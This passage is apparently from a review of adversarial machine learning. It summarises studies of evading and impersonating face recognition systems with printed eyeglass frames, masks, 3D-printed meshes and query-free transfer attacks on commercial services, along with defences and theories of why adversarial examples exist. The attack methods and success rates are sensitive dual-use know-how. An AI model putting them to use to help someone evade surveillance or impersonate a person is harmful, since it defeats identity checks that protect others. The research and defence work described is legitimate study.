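| Neither training set nor architecture | 76% | 11% | 2% | 28% |
| Training set only | 79% | 13% | 3% | 36% |
| Architecture only | 91% | 55% | 40% | 68% |
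| Both | 98% | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Every attack works almost perfectly when the attacker has full knowledge, and the eyeglass frames succeed about one time in nine when the attacker has none. Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps far more than knowing the training data. Their numbers clearly support this, but an attacker who was given the architecture may have known more than that. They built each closed-set network from a publicly available network with trained weights. If a substitute with the same architecture started from the same weights, as the description suggests, the attacker already knew most of the network.

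Even the attacker in the first row knew which people the classifier was trained to recognize. When Tong and colleagues withheld the training photographs, they trained the substitute model on other photographs of the same 100 people. An outsider who did not know who was enrolled could not have done this.

They also tested two open-set systems with photographs of 100 people, using a threshold at which one in a thousand pairs of different people would pass as the same person. When the attacker knew neither the training set nor the architecture, eyeglass frames dodged VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54%, compared with 23% and 13% for the closed-set versions. Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable, but PGD succeeded less often on the open-set versions than on the closed-set ones, with 26% against 40% for VGGFace and 55% against 83% for FaceNet. The standard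 for dodging also differs between the two kinds of system, because an open-set attacker only has to fall below the threshold, so part of the difference in results may come from the task rather than the networks.

Tong and colleagues added the glasses, stickers and masks only by editing image files. They regard this as a cautious way to estimate robustness, since an attacker who has to print and wear these objects has less freedom than one who can edit the image directly.

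### A commercial system that the attacker cannot query

An attacker often cannot query a real system repeatedly. A cash machine that recognises faces, for example, could alert the account holder after one failed attempt. In *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018), Tang, Wang and Zhang therefore tested only transfer attacks, against three online services and a commercial product from SenseTime.

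The researchers first showed that impersonation attacks succeed less often when the substitute network has less training data than the victim. Between two networks of the same design, the attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time when both had comparable amounts of data, 14.5% when the substitute had a tenth as much as the victim, and 7.1% when it had a hundredth. SenseTime had trained its system on more than 20 million photographs, several times as many as the researchers had.

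The researchers used additional images of the attacker and the person to be impersonated to make the substitute models good at recognising just those two people. They then searched for a photograph whose feature vectors, averaged over four substitutes, were close to the target's. Against the SenseTime product, this raised the success rate of impersonation from 11% to 62% and that of dodging from 70% to 89%. Against the online services, impersonation succeeded in 69% to 85% of cases and dodging in 95% to 98%.

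All four systems compared pairs of photographs, and Tang and colleagues counted a success only if the similarity score crossed the system's own threshold in the direction the attack intended. If the system found no face in an image, they counted it as a failure. For dodging, they compared the altered photograph with the original, which is harder to evade than a different picture of the same person. These choices make the success rates more convincing.

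However, the attacker could change the whole image file, and the people involved each had at least 100 photographs in a public collection. Tang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could follow a less photographed victim and record videos. They estimate that the computing power would cost about $10,000, so the attack is better suited to a particular person than to random strangers.

### Physical attacks from 2023 to 2026

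Later researchers replaced flat frames with 3D shapes. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes coloured, 3D-printed shapes that volunteers wore on their faces. The shapes allowed them to impersonate others on a mobile phone, an automated access control system and two commercial recognition services. Unlike a flat pattern, which looks different from each angle, a printed shape follows the contours of the face, which may help it work on networks other than the one used to design it.

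*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) searches for a printed patch by querying a network without using its gradients. In most of the video examples, the wearer's face with the patch on was more similar to unrelated people's faces than to the wearer's own. The patch also worked against a FaceNet model that was not used in the search, though one additional model is a narrow test of transfer.

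Attacks can transfer between face networks much better in one direction than the other. When Sharif and colleagues tested their 2019 videos on the other type of network, 44% to 52% of the video frames that had dodged a VGG network also dodged OpenFace, but only 20% to 28% of those that had dodged OpenFace also dodged VGG. This is partly because OpenFace is easier to confuse. Adding ordinary-looking eyeglass frames to photographs caused dodging in 14% to 22% of cases on OpenFace and 3% to 5% on VGG.

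Commercial systems remain harder to fool. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of these methods as privacy protection, says that a central challenge is transferring attacks to unknown commercial systems without querying them. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) finds that physical attacks have become more robust and transfer better, but that many still need special equipment, a manufactured object or a separate calculation for each person. To walk through a city unrecognised, a person would have to fool many different systems with the same object, and none of these studies demonstrates this.

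### Defences made for faces

Glasses and masks change a small area by a large amount, so adversarial training with small changes over the whole image does not prepare a network for them. A defence called DOA instead trains the network on faces partly covered by rectangles of adversarial pixels. Tong and colleagues reported that it improved the robustness of a VGG face network against eyeglass frames by 80%.

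They retrained their five closed-set networks with DOA and attacked them again. The VGG network classified more than 70% of faces correctly under the frames and stickers, but the coloured face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on every network except FaceNet. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against frames and stickers. A network that resists one kind of covering can evidently remain vulnerable to another, which an attacker can use instead.

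Detecting the attack has not worked much better. In their 2019 work, Sharif and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise adversarial inputs to VGG. In a test on 20 new people, it caught every adversarial image made without taking the detector into account, and it raised no false alarms. When they included the detector in the generator's training, dodging still succeeded every time and impersonation succeeded in at least 90% of digital attempts. The only visible change was that the frames looked slightly less realistic.

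Tang and colleagues tried defensive distillation on one of their own networks. It lowered the rate of dodging only from 89.6% to 88.8% and the rate of impersonation from 49% to 45.6%. They suggested training a commercial system on photographs that all carry a secret pattern, so that outsiders could not build a good substitute, but they did not test the idea.

A defence for face recognition must also avoid rejecting genuine users. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that try to remove adversarial noise only from images that a detector has flagged, because cleaning every photograph would cause too many of these rejections. Any attack the detector misses keeps its adversarial noise, and a false alarm may still cause the system to reject an enrolled person.

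### Controlled cameras, liveness checks and guards

The physical eyeglass tests resemble conditions at an indoor entrance where people stop and look at the camera. The 2019 tests added a dimmable lamp but kept the wearer at a fixed distance. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a street camera would be much harder to fool, since the attacker controls neither the light nor the distance. The high dodging rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the glasses would work against outdoor surveillance.

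Many entrances and phones also use a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present rather than a photograph or a mask. Such checks can stop many crude impersonations, such as holding up a picture from a social network. A person wearing printed frames is alive and moves naturally, which leaves fewer signs of an attack to detect, but neither eyeglass study included a liveness check. The work on 3D meshes did test commercial anti-spoofing services, and the worn shapes passed them with a high success rate. Some checks, such as those that use depth or infrared cameras, measure properties that a colour pattern does not control.

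The small number of wearers is a more serious limit. Both eyeglass studies used the same three people, all members of the research team. Dozens of photographs of one person in one room are not independent trials, so the 100% dodging rate on network C amounts to three successes in three people. Even if the wearers were a random sample, an attack that works for only 37% of people would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% level. The true rate may well be higher, since dodging also worked on the other networks, but three people are too few to show how it varies with age, skin colour or face shape. The digital tests cover more people but omit the printing and photographing steps.

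Finally, the frames may look suspicious to a guard. To test this, Sharif and colleagues showed 301 people pictures of frames for their 2019 study and asked which were real designs. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the generated frames made for physical attacks and 34% of those made with the 2016 method. The newer frames therefore looked more realistic than the 2016 ones, but people could still tell them from real designs more often than chance would explain. Participants saw flat pictures rather than frames on a person's face, and they knew that some were artificial. A guard at an entrance would have a better view but much less reason to study someone's glasses.

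The information on the guard's screen probably matters more. In 2016, network B classified a 41-year-old man as Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. Anyone who compared his face with the name or the gallery photograph would have stopped him at once. But a successful dodge on a watch-list camera raises no alert, so the guard has no photograph to compare with the person's face.

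## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

The same attacks fool digit classifiers, photograph classifiers and face recognition systems, but researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. An explanation has to account for why a tiny change in a chosen direction fools a network that withstands much larger random noise. Ideally, it would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and why the networks so often assign the same wrong label.

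### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered the first explanation in 2013, comparing adversarial examples to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, yet a real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational. Adversarial examples might likewise be so improbable that they never appear in a test set, but lie close to every image in it.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one, so it makes no mistakes on randomly drawn numbers, although there is an error arbitrarily close to each of them. The 2013 paper offered little explanation of why training would produce such a rule, beyond the strong nonlinearity of deep networks.

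The analogy can't be literally true of a neural network. The logits change continuously with the pixels, so if the correct class has any lead, it stays ahead within some small radius of the image. A looser version, in which adversarial images form many small, isolated pockets, is possible. If it were right, changing an adversarial image slightly more should remove its wrong label, but in Tabacof and Valle's noise tests, most such images had many misclassified neighbours.

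Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction by varying amounts and plotted the logits. The network gave wrong labels over wide, continuous ranges of movement. To test whether the errors were quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove, they also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combined them. The combined classifier still had an error rate of 91.1% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and 87.9% when the perturbations were computed for only one of the twelve networks.

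Transfer is also hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in pockets of input space. There is no obvious reason why networks with different weights would have pockets in the same places, let alone assign the same wrong label to the inputs in them.

### How far each layer can stretch a perturbation

The 2013 paper also contains a more mathematical analysis, which does not depend on the analogy. For each layer $\phi_k$ of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed a number $L_k$ such that

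$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x + r)\|_2 \le L_k\,\|r\|_2$$

for every input $x$ and every perturbation $r$. For a fully connected layer, $L_k$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, meaning the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. For a convolutional layer, they obtained the same quantity from the Fourier transform of the filters. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds nothing.

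The bound was 2.75 for the first convolutional layer, between 7 and 11 for the other four, and between 3.12 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Multiplying all eight gives about 793,000. As far as these bounds go, a perturbation of length 1 could therefore change the logits by a vector of length 793,000. (Szegedy and colleagues assume that max-pooling never lengthens a perturbation. AlexNet's pooling windows overlap, so one value can be the largest in four of them at once, and each pooling layer can actually double the length.)

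As Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge, a large product of the layers' bounds does not prove that adversarial examples exist. The direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a bound of 10 and the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged.

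Even when a network does amplify a perturbation, the predicted class may not change, for example if all the logits rise equally. The effect also depends on the size of the margin. Scaling up a linear classifier's weights and bias by the same factor raises the bound on how much it can amplify a perturbation, but doesn't move the decision boundary.

A small bound, however, does guarantee some robustness. If the top logit leads by $g$ and the whole network has the bound $L$, no perturbation shorter than $g/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the label. For AlexNet, a lead of 20 would guarantee the label only up to a distance of about 0.00002, far less than one grey level in one pixel. The bound is therefore consistent with adversarial examples but gives almost no information about how close they are. Szegedy and colleagues did not claim that the bound explains transfer. They suggested penalising large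 layer bounds during training.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the pockets explanation with nearly the opposite idea, that networks are too linear. They argued that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one grey level, because an 8-bit image file discards differences that small. But in a linear classifier, the effects of these changes add up if they all push the output in the same direction.

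Suppose that a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and that its weights have a mean absolute value of $m$. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the score by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with $n = 3{,}072$, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.031$ (about 8 grey levels), the change is 0.95. If the pixels moved up or down at random and the weights were equal in size, the typical change would be only about 0.017. The combined effect of the pixel changes grows with $n$, even though the size of each one does not depend on $n$.

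Extending the explanation from linear classifiers to deep networks requires also assuming that deep networks behave almost linearly close to an image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers have encouraged this by using ReLU and maxout units, which are easy to train precisely when they act linearly. The success of FGSM supports this assumption, as does the finding that the target class's logit rises almost linearly on the way to a Carlini-Wagner example, with a correlation above 0.9.

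They also tried a highly nonlinear model, the radial basis function network. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Deeper networks with similar units were very hard to train, and every one nonlinear enough to resist the attack did badly even on its training images.

Transfer follows naturally from the linear account. Networks that learn the same task should end up with similar effective weights, even from different training images, because that is what generalising means. A perturbation made for one network then only has to point in roughly the right direction to fool another. Similar weights also explain why the networks agree on the wrong label, at least for errors that a linear classifier would make too.

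### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin first object that the formula $\varepsilon m n$ covers only the perturbation's effect. That effect grows when an image gains pixels, but so does the score of the original image, and their ratio may stay the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side, which gave over 50 times as many inputs. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 distance of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, so the larger images were hardly any easier to attack.

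This shows that resolution alone is not the cause, but it is a weaker test of the general argument because enlarging a digit mostly copies existing information. If the added weights had signs unrelated to the pixel values, the original score would grow only with $\sqrt{n}$, and the perturbation's effect would grow faster, as Goodfellow and colleagues say.

The second objection is based on a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A trained support vector machine puts nearly all its weight on the right half, spread evenly. Changing the label therefore requires shifting the right half past mid-grey, at which point a person would also say the image has changed class. Many small changes do add up here, but the margin is too large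 for them to change the label.

Tanay and Griffin argue that linear classifiers on MNIST are a poor model of deep networks on photographs. The perturbations for the 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the perturbation in the panda example is invisible and looks like noise when magnified.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the second premise directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every point where this happens on the straight line between two images, which divides the line into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. If an image and its FGSM version lay in the same linear region, the line between them would be a single piece.

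Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear pieces along the FGSM direction. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their datasets, this direction tended to have more pieces per unit of distance than a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36, though the ratio was 0.99 or less in a quarter of cases. Because the pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that the fundamental assumption of the linear account is false.

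That conclusion seems a little too strong. A gradient has one entry per pixel, so it can change enormously in directions the attack doesn't take while the slope along the attack's path stays steady. A gradient that goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$ changes by 300%, but the slope along the first axis stays at 1. The support from the logits is also weaker than it looks, because a correlation above 0.9 doesn't show that the gradient at the original image predicts what happens farther away. A quantity that grows with the cube of the distance has a correlation of 0.92 with that distance, even though its slope at the start is zero.

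Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the linear account. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones over the same distance, so they were more linear. A defender of the account can reply that a robust network is linear with a gentle slope, and that vulnerability depends on the total $\varepsilon m n$ relative to the margin. This reply is reasonable, but it requires giving up the claim that networks are too linear.

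The strongest evidence against the near-linearity explanation would be networks that small perturbations fool easily even though the gradient at the original image predicts no change of label. Targeted attacks on ImageNet come close, because a single step nearly always failed while many small steps nearly always succeeded. Near-linearity probably explains why untargeted errors are so easy to find, but it probably explains less about how an attacker reaches a chosen label.

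### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the observation that real images fill only a thin part of pixel space and hardly vary along some directions. A decision boundary can tilt far in such a direction without changing the label of any real image, but the tilt brings it very close to those images.

Suppose images have two coordinates. The first has a variance of 1 and determines the class, and the second has a variance of $10^{-6}$ and carries no information about the class. A boundary at right angles to the first axis separates the classes well. Tanay and Griffin calculate that, for normally distributed data, increasing the boundary's tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of images. For an image at $(1, 0)$, however, the distance to the boundary falls from $\cos 9° = 0.99$ to $\cos 81° = 0.16$. Random noise in thousands of dimensions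 would seldom point towards the tilted boundary, but an attack finds that direction quickly.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" measures how far a linear classifier's decision boundary tilts from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Some tilt improves accuracy, but beyond a certain angle, more tilt only makes the classifier easier to fool. The paper attributes this excess tilt to overfitting, which stronger regularisation can prevent. The 2013 results for linear MNIST classifiers are consistent with this explanation, since heavier weight decay made the classifiers harder to fool but less accurate.

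The mathematics behind the boundary-tilting explanation covers only linear classifiers. It shows that boundaries can tilt, but it doesn't show that the boundaries of deep networks do. The explanation also has trouble accounting for adversarial examples that transfer between networks. If the tilt comes from overfitting, the boundaries of networks trained on different images should tilt in different directions, unless something in the data or the training method favours the same ones. An experiment from 2019 suggests that many of the directions attackers use carry real information about the class, which would also count against the explanation.

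### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well, both in the training set and in new images. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor a visible feature, such as an ear, over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

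They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

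For example, suppose one feature averages 0.5 and an attacker can shift it by 0.8. Under attack, the average becomes $-0.3$, so the feature points to the wrong class. A second feature averages only 0.3, but an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, which leaves 0.2. Ordinary training relies more on the first feature, while adversarial training has to rely on the second.

#### Training on images with the wrong labels

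The main experiment is simple enough to describe in full:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a particular other one.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network output the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it now looks like a picture with the wrong label.
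5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second could learn nothing from them that would help on unaltered photographs. These are the accuracies on the clean test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
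| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result. If the rule labels every visible cat in the training set "dog", a network that learned from the visible animals would call every cat in the test set a dog, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The network must therefore have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though the visible ones predicted the training labels equally well.

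In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same values in the network's last hidden layer as the training image. The resulting images contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy and was fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the newly trained network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. They concluded that the lack of robustness comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

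#### The same geometry with a different cause

Ilyas and colleagues also analyze two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier has the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For example, if $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.001, the weights are $(1, 100)$. This classifier is 99.95% accurate, but its boundary passes within 0.11 of each class mean. Using the first coordinate alone would put the boundary at a distance of 1 from each mean and lower the accuracy to 84%.

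This boundary tilts along a direction of low variance, as Tanay and Griffin describe, but here the class means differ slightly along that direction, so the tilt improves accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training in this model acts roughly as if every direction had some extra variance, which reduces the weight on the second coordinate. That would help to explain why adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on ordinary images, though they also give a similar setting in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

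The relabelling experiment can distinguish between the two accounts. If the perturbations followed directions that carried no information, the new network would learn to rely on those directions and then perform at chance on clean images. Its accuracy was far above chance, so overfitting can't fully explain adversarial examples.

#### Transfer

Two networks trained on the same kind of images should find many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that adds the patterns of another class will affect both. This would also explain why both networks can assign the same wrong label, since the added patterns actually belong to that class.

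To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 more often fooled the designs that reached higher accuracy on clean images. This matched the prediction, though five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

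#### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, several with new experiments. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even commenters who began as sceptics replicated and largely extended the results. However, they also found limits to what the results prove.

One possible flaw in the experiment is that perturbations towards a class may contain a little of what people would recognise as that class. Goh (2019) measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* and, according to Ilyas and colleagues, found that it can account for a small amount of the accuracy when targets are random. It can't explain the accuracy when targets follow a fixed rule, because the visible features then point to the wrong answer.

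*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the definition of a feature is also looser than it seems, because adding a useless but fragile quantity to a useful and robust one gives a sum that formally counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point but reply that networks trained on perturbations of that kind would not generalise, so the experiments show more than the definition requires.

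The most important reply, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist and argue that the result supports their theory, since the perturbations that failed to transfer were also the ones from which the new network learned nothing useful. Their theory therefore explains many adversarial examples, and probably most of those that transfer, but removing every fragile feature from the data would not necessarily make a network safe.

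#### Do the fragile features help other kinds of learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature should count as real only if it helps with more than one task. They made robust and non-robust versions of two datasets by the same method as in 2019. Besides ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached with ordinary images.

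On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, supervised learning scored 0.88 with robust features and 0.65 with non-robust ones, while diffusion scored 0.86 and 0.14. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.79 and 0.43. Adversarial examples made for one method also hardly transferred to the others. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

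The test is somewhat biased against those features because a supervised network had selected them. A method that never sees labels gains little from a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The results are evidence against the stronger idea that any good learner will find these patterns, but they don't undermine the finding that the patterns predict labels on clean images.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust dataset had little robustness under AutoAttack, especially when trained with label-free methods. This weakens the claim that a network's vulnerability depends only on its training data.

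### Errors in high-dimensional space

According to another group of explanations, adversarial examples are unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces, whatever the network has learned. These explanations rest on theorems about how probability is distributed, such as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s.

Assume that every pixel value is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a classifier makes errors on a set of images with total probability $p$. The theorem says that the probability of a random image lying within an L2 distance $d$ of an error is at least

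$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all images lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error. Two random images with 3,072 values are typically about $78\sigma$ apart, so the nearest error is only about 3% as far away as another random image. Better accuracy hardly helps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises the distance from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$.

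The theorem holds for every possible classifier, including a person, which suggests that applying it to photographs is a mistake. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, while the theorem assumes that they are independent. One can also check the prediction on MNIST, where the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If digits were noise with that spread, half of all images would be within a distance of about 0.8 of an image that a network with a 0.5% error rate misclassifies. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on a network with that error rate needed an average distance of 1.36, even for the easiest wrong label. An attack can miss closer errors, but this one would have to overestimate the distance by a lot for the prediction to hold.

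Correlated pixels weaken the conclusion further. If images varied in only ten independent directions, two images would typically be about $4.5\sigma$ apart, and a distance of $2.33\sigma$ would no longer be small. Ilyas and colleagues say that theories like this one often fail to capture what happens in practice. The theorem also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since it shows that errors are close by without showing that two networks make the same ones.

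The 2026 measurements by Salvatore and colleagues suggest an explanation that depends on the network rather than on the distribution of images. They found that the region an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class has roughly 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072. If that region were a flat subspace, a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction would lie only 0.06 away from it. For the most robust networks, where they measured 250 dimensions, the distance would be 0.96. Real class regions are not flat, so these distances are only a rough guide, but they show how a region that extends in nearly every direction can pass close to every photograph.

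Regions of this size would make it likely that one perturbation causes two networks to misclassify an image, but they would not explain why both networks assign it the same wrong class. This explanation would be wrong if a network trained so that its classes covered few directions were just as easy to fool as before.

### Features that share directions inside a network

A more recent explanation, from interpretability research, involves superposition, in which a network represents features as directions that overlap slightly. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that needs several thousand features has to let their directions overlap. This usually does little harm because only a few features are present in any one image.

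In the smallest example, two units represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. With hundreds of units, the overlaps are much smaller, but an attacker can combine many more of them. If 1,000 unrelated features each overlap a target feature by 0.04, changing each by 0.02, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, shifts the target's reading by $1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.04 = 0.8$. This is the sum $\varepsilon m n$ again, applied to features inside the network.

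Superposition could explain perturbations that look like noise, because such perturbations need not contain anything that belongs to the target class. For the same reason, it fits Nakkiran's examples better than the relabelling experiment. It explains transfer only if different networks overlap the same features, which might happen if which features overlap depends on the data, for instance on which features seldom occur together. A network with little overlap that was still easy to fool would be strong evidence against this explanation. This is hard to test in an ordinary image classifier because nobody has a complete list of its features.

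### Do perturbations affect people?

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon. They argue that a perturbation seems meaningless only because people don't use the patterns it changes. Experiments with human viewers could test this claim.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues produced perturbed images that could fool people who saw them only briefly, a result that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* calls surprising. If the pattern itself causes the effect, human vision must share some of the networks' sensitivities, at least in the first moments of seeing. Pockets or overfitted boundaries would be a poor explanation for this, since they should be specific to each network. Features present in the images would explain it better.

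People make more mistakes on any degraded picture when they see it only briefly, so a test of adversarial images on people under a time limit needs a control. A good control is the same perturbation turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but no longer lines up with the object. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog in a glimpse but corrects the mistake a second later still supplies the right label, so the image meets the definition of an adversarial example for the network.

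Bartoldson and colleagues gave labellers unlimited time to look at pictures altered to attack robust networks, and for some of the pictures most labellers chose the same label as the network. Adversarial training seems to remove many of the patterns that only a network can use, so an attacker also has to change some of the features that people look at.
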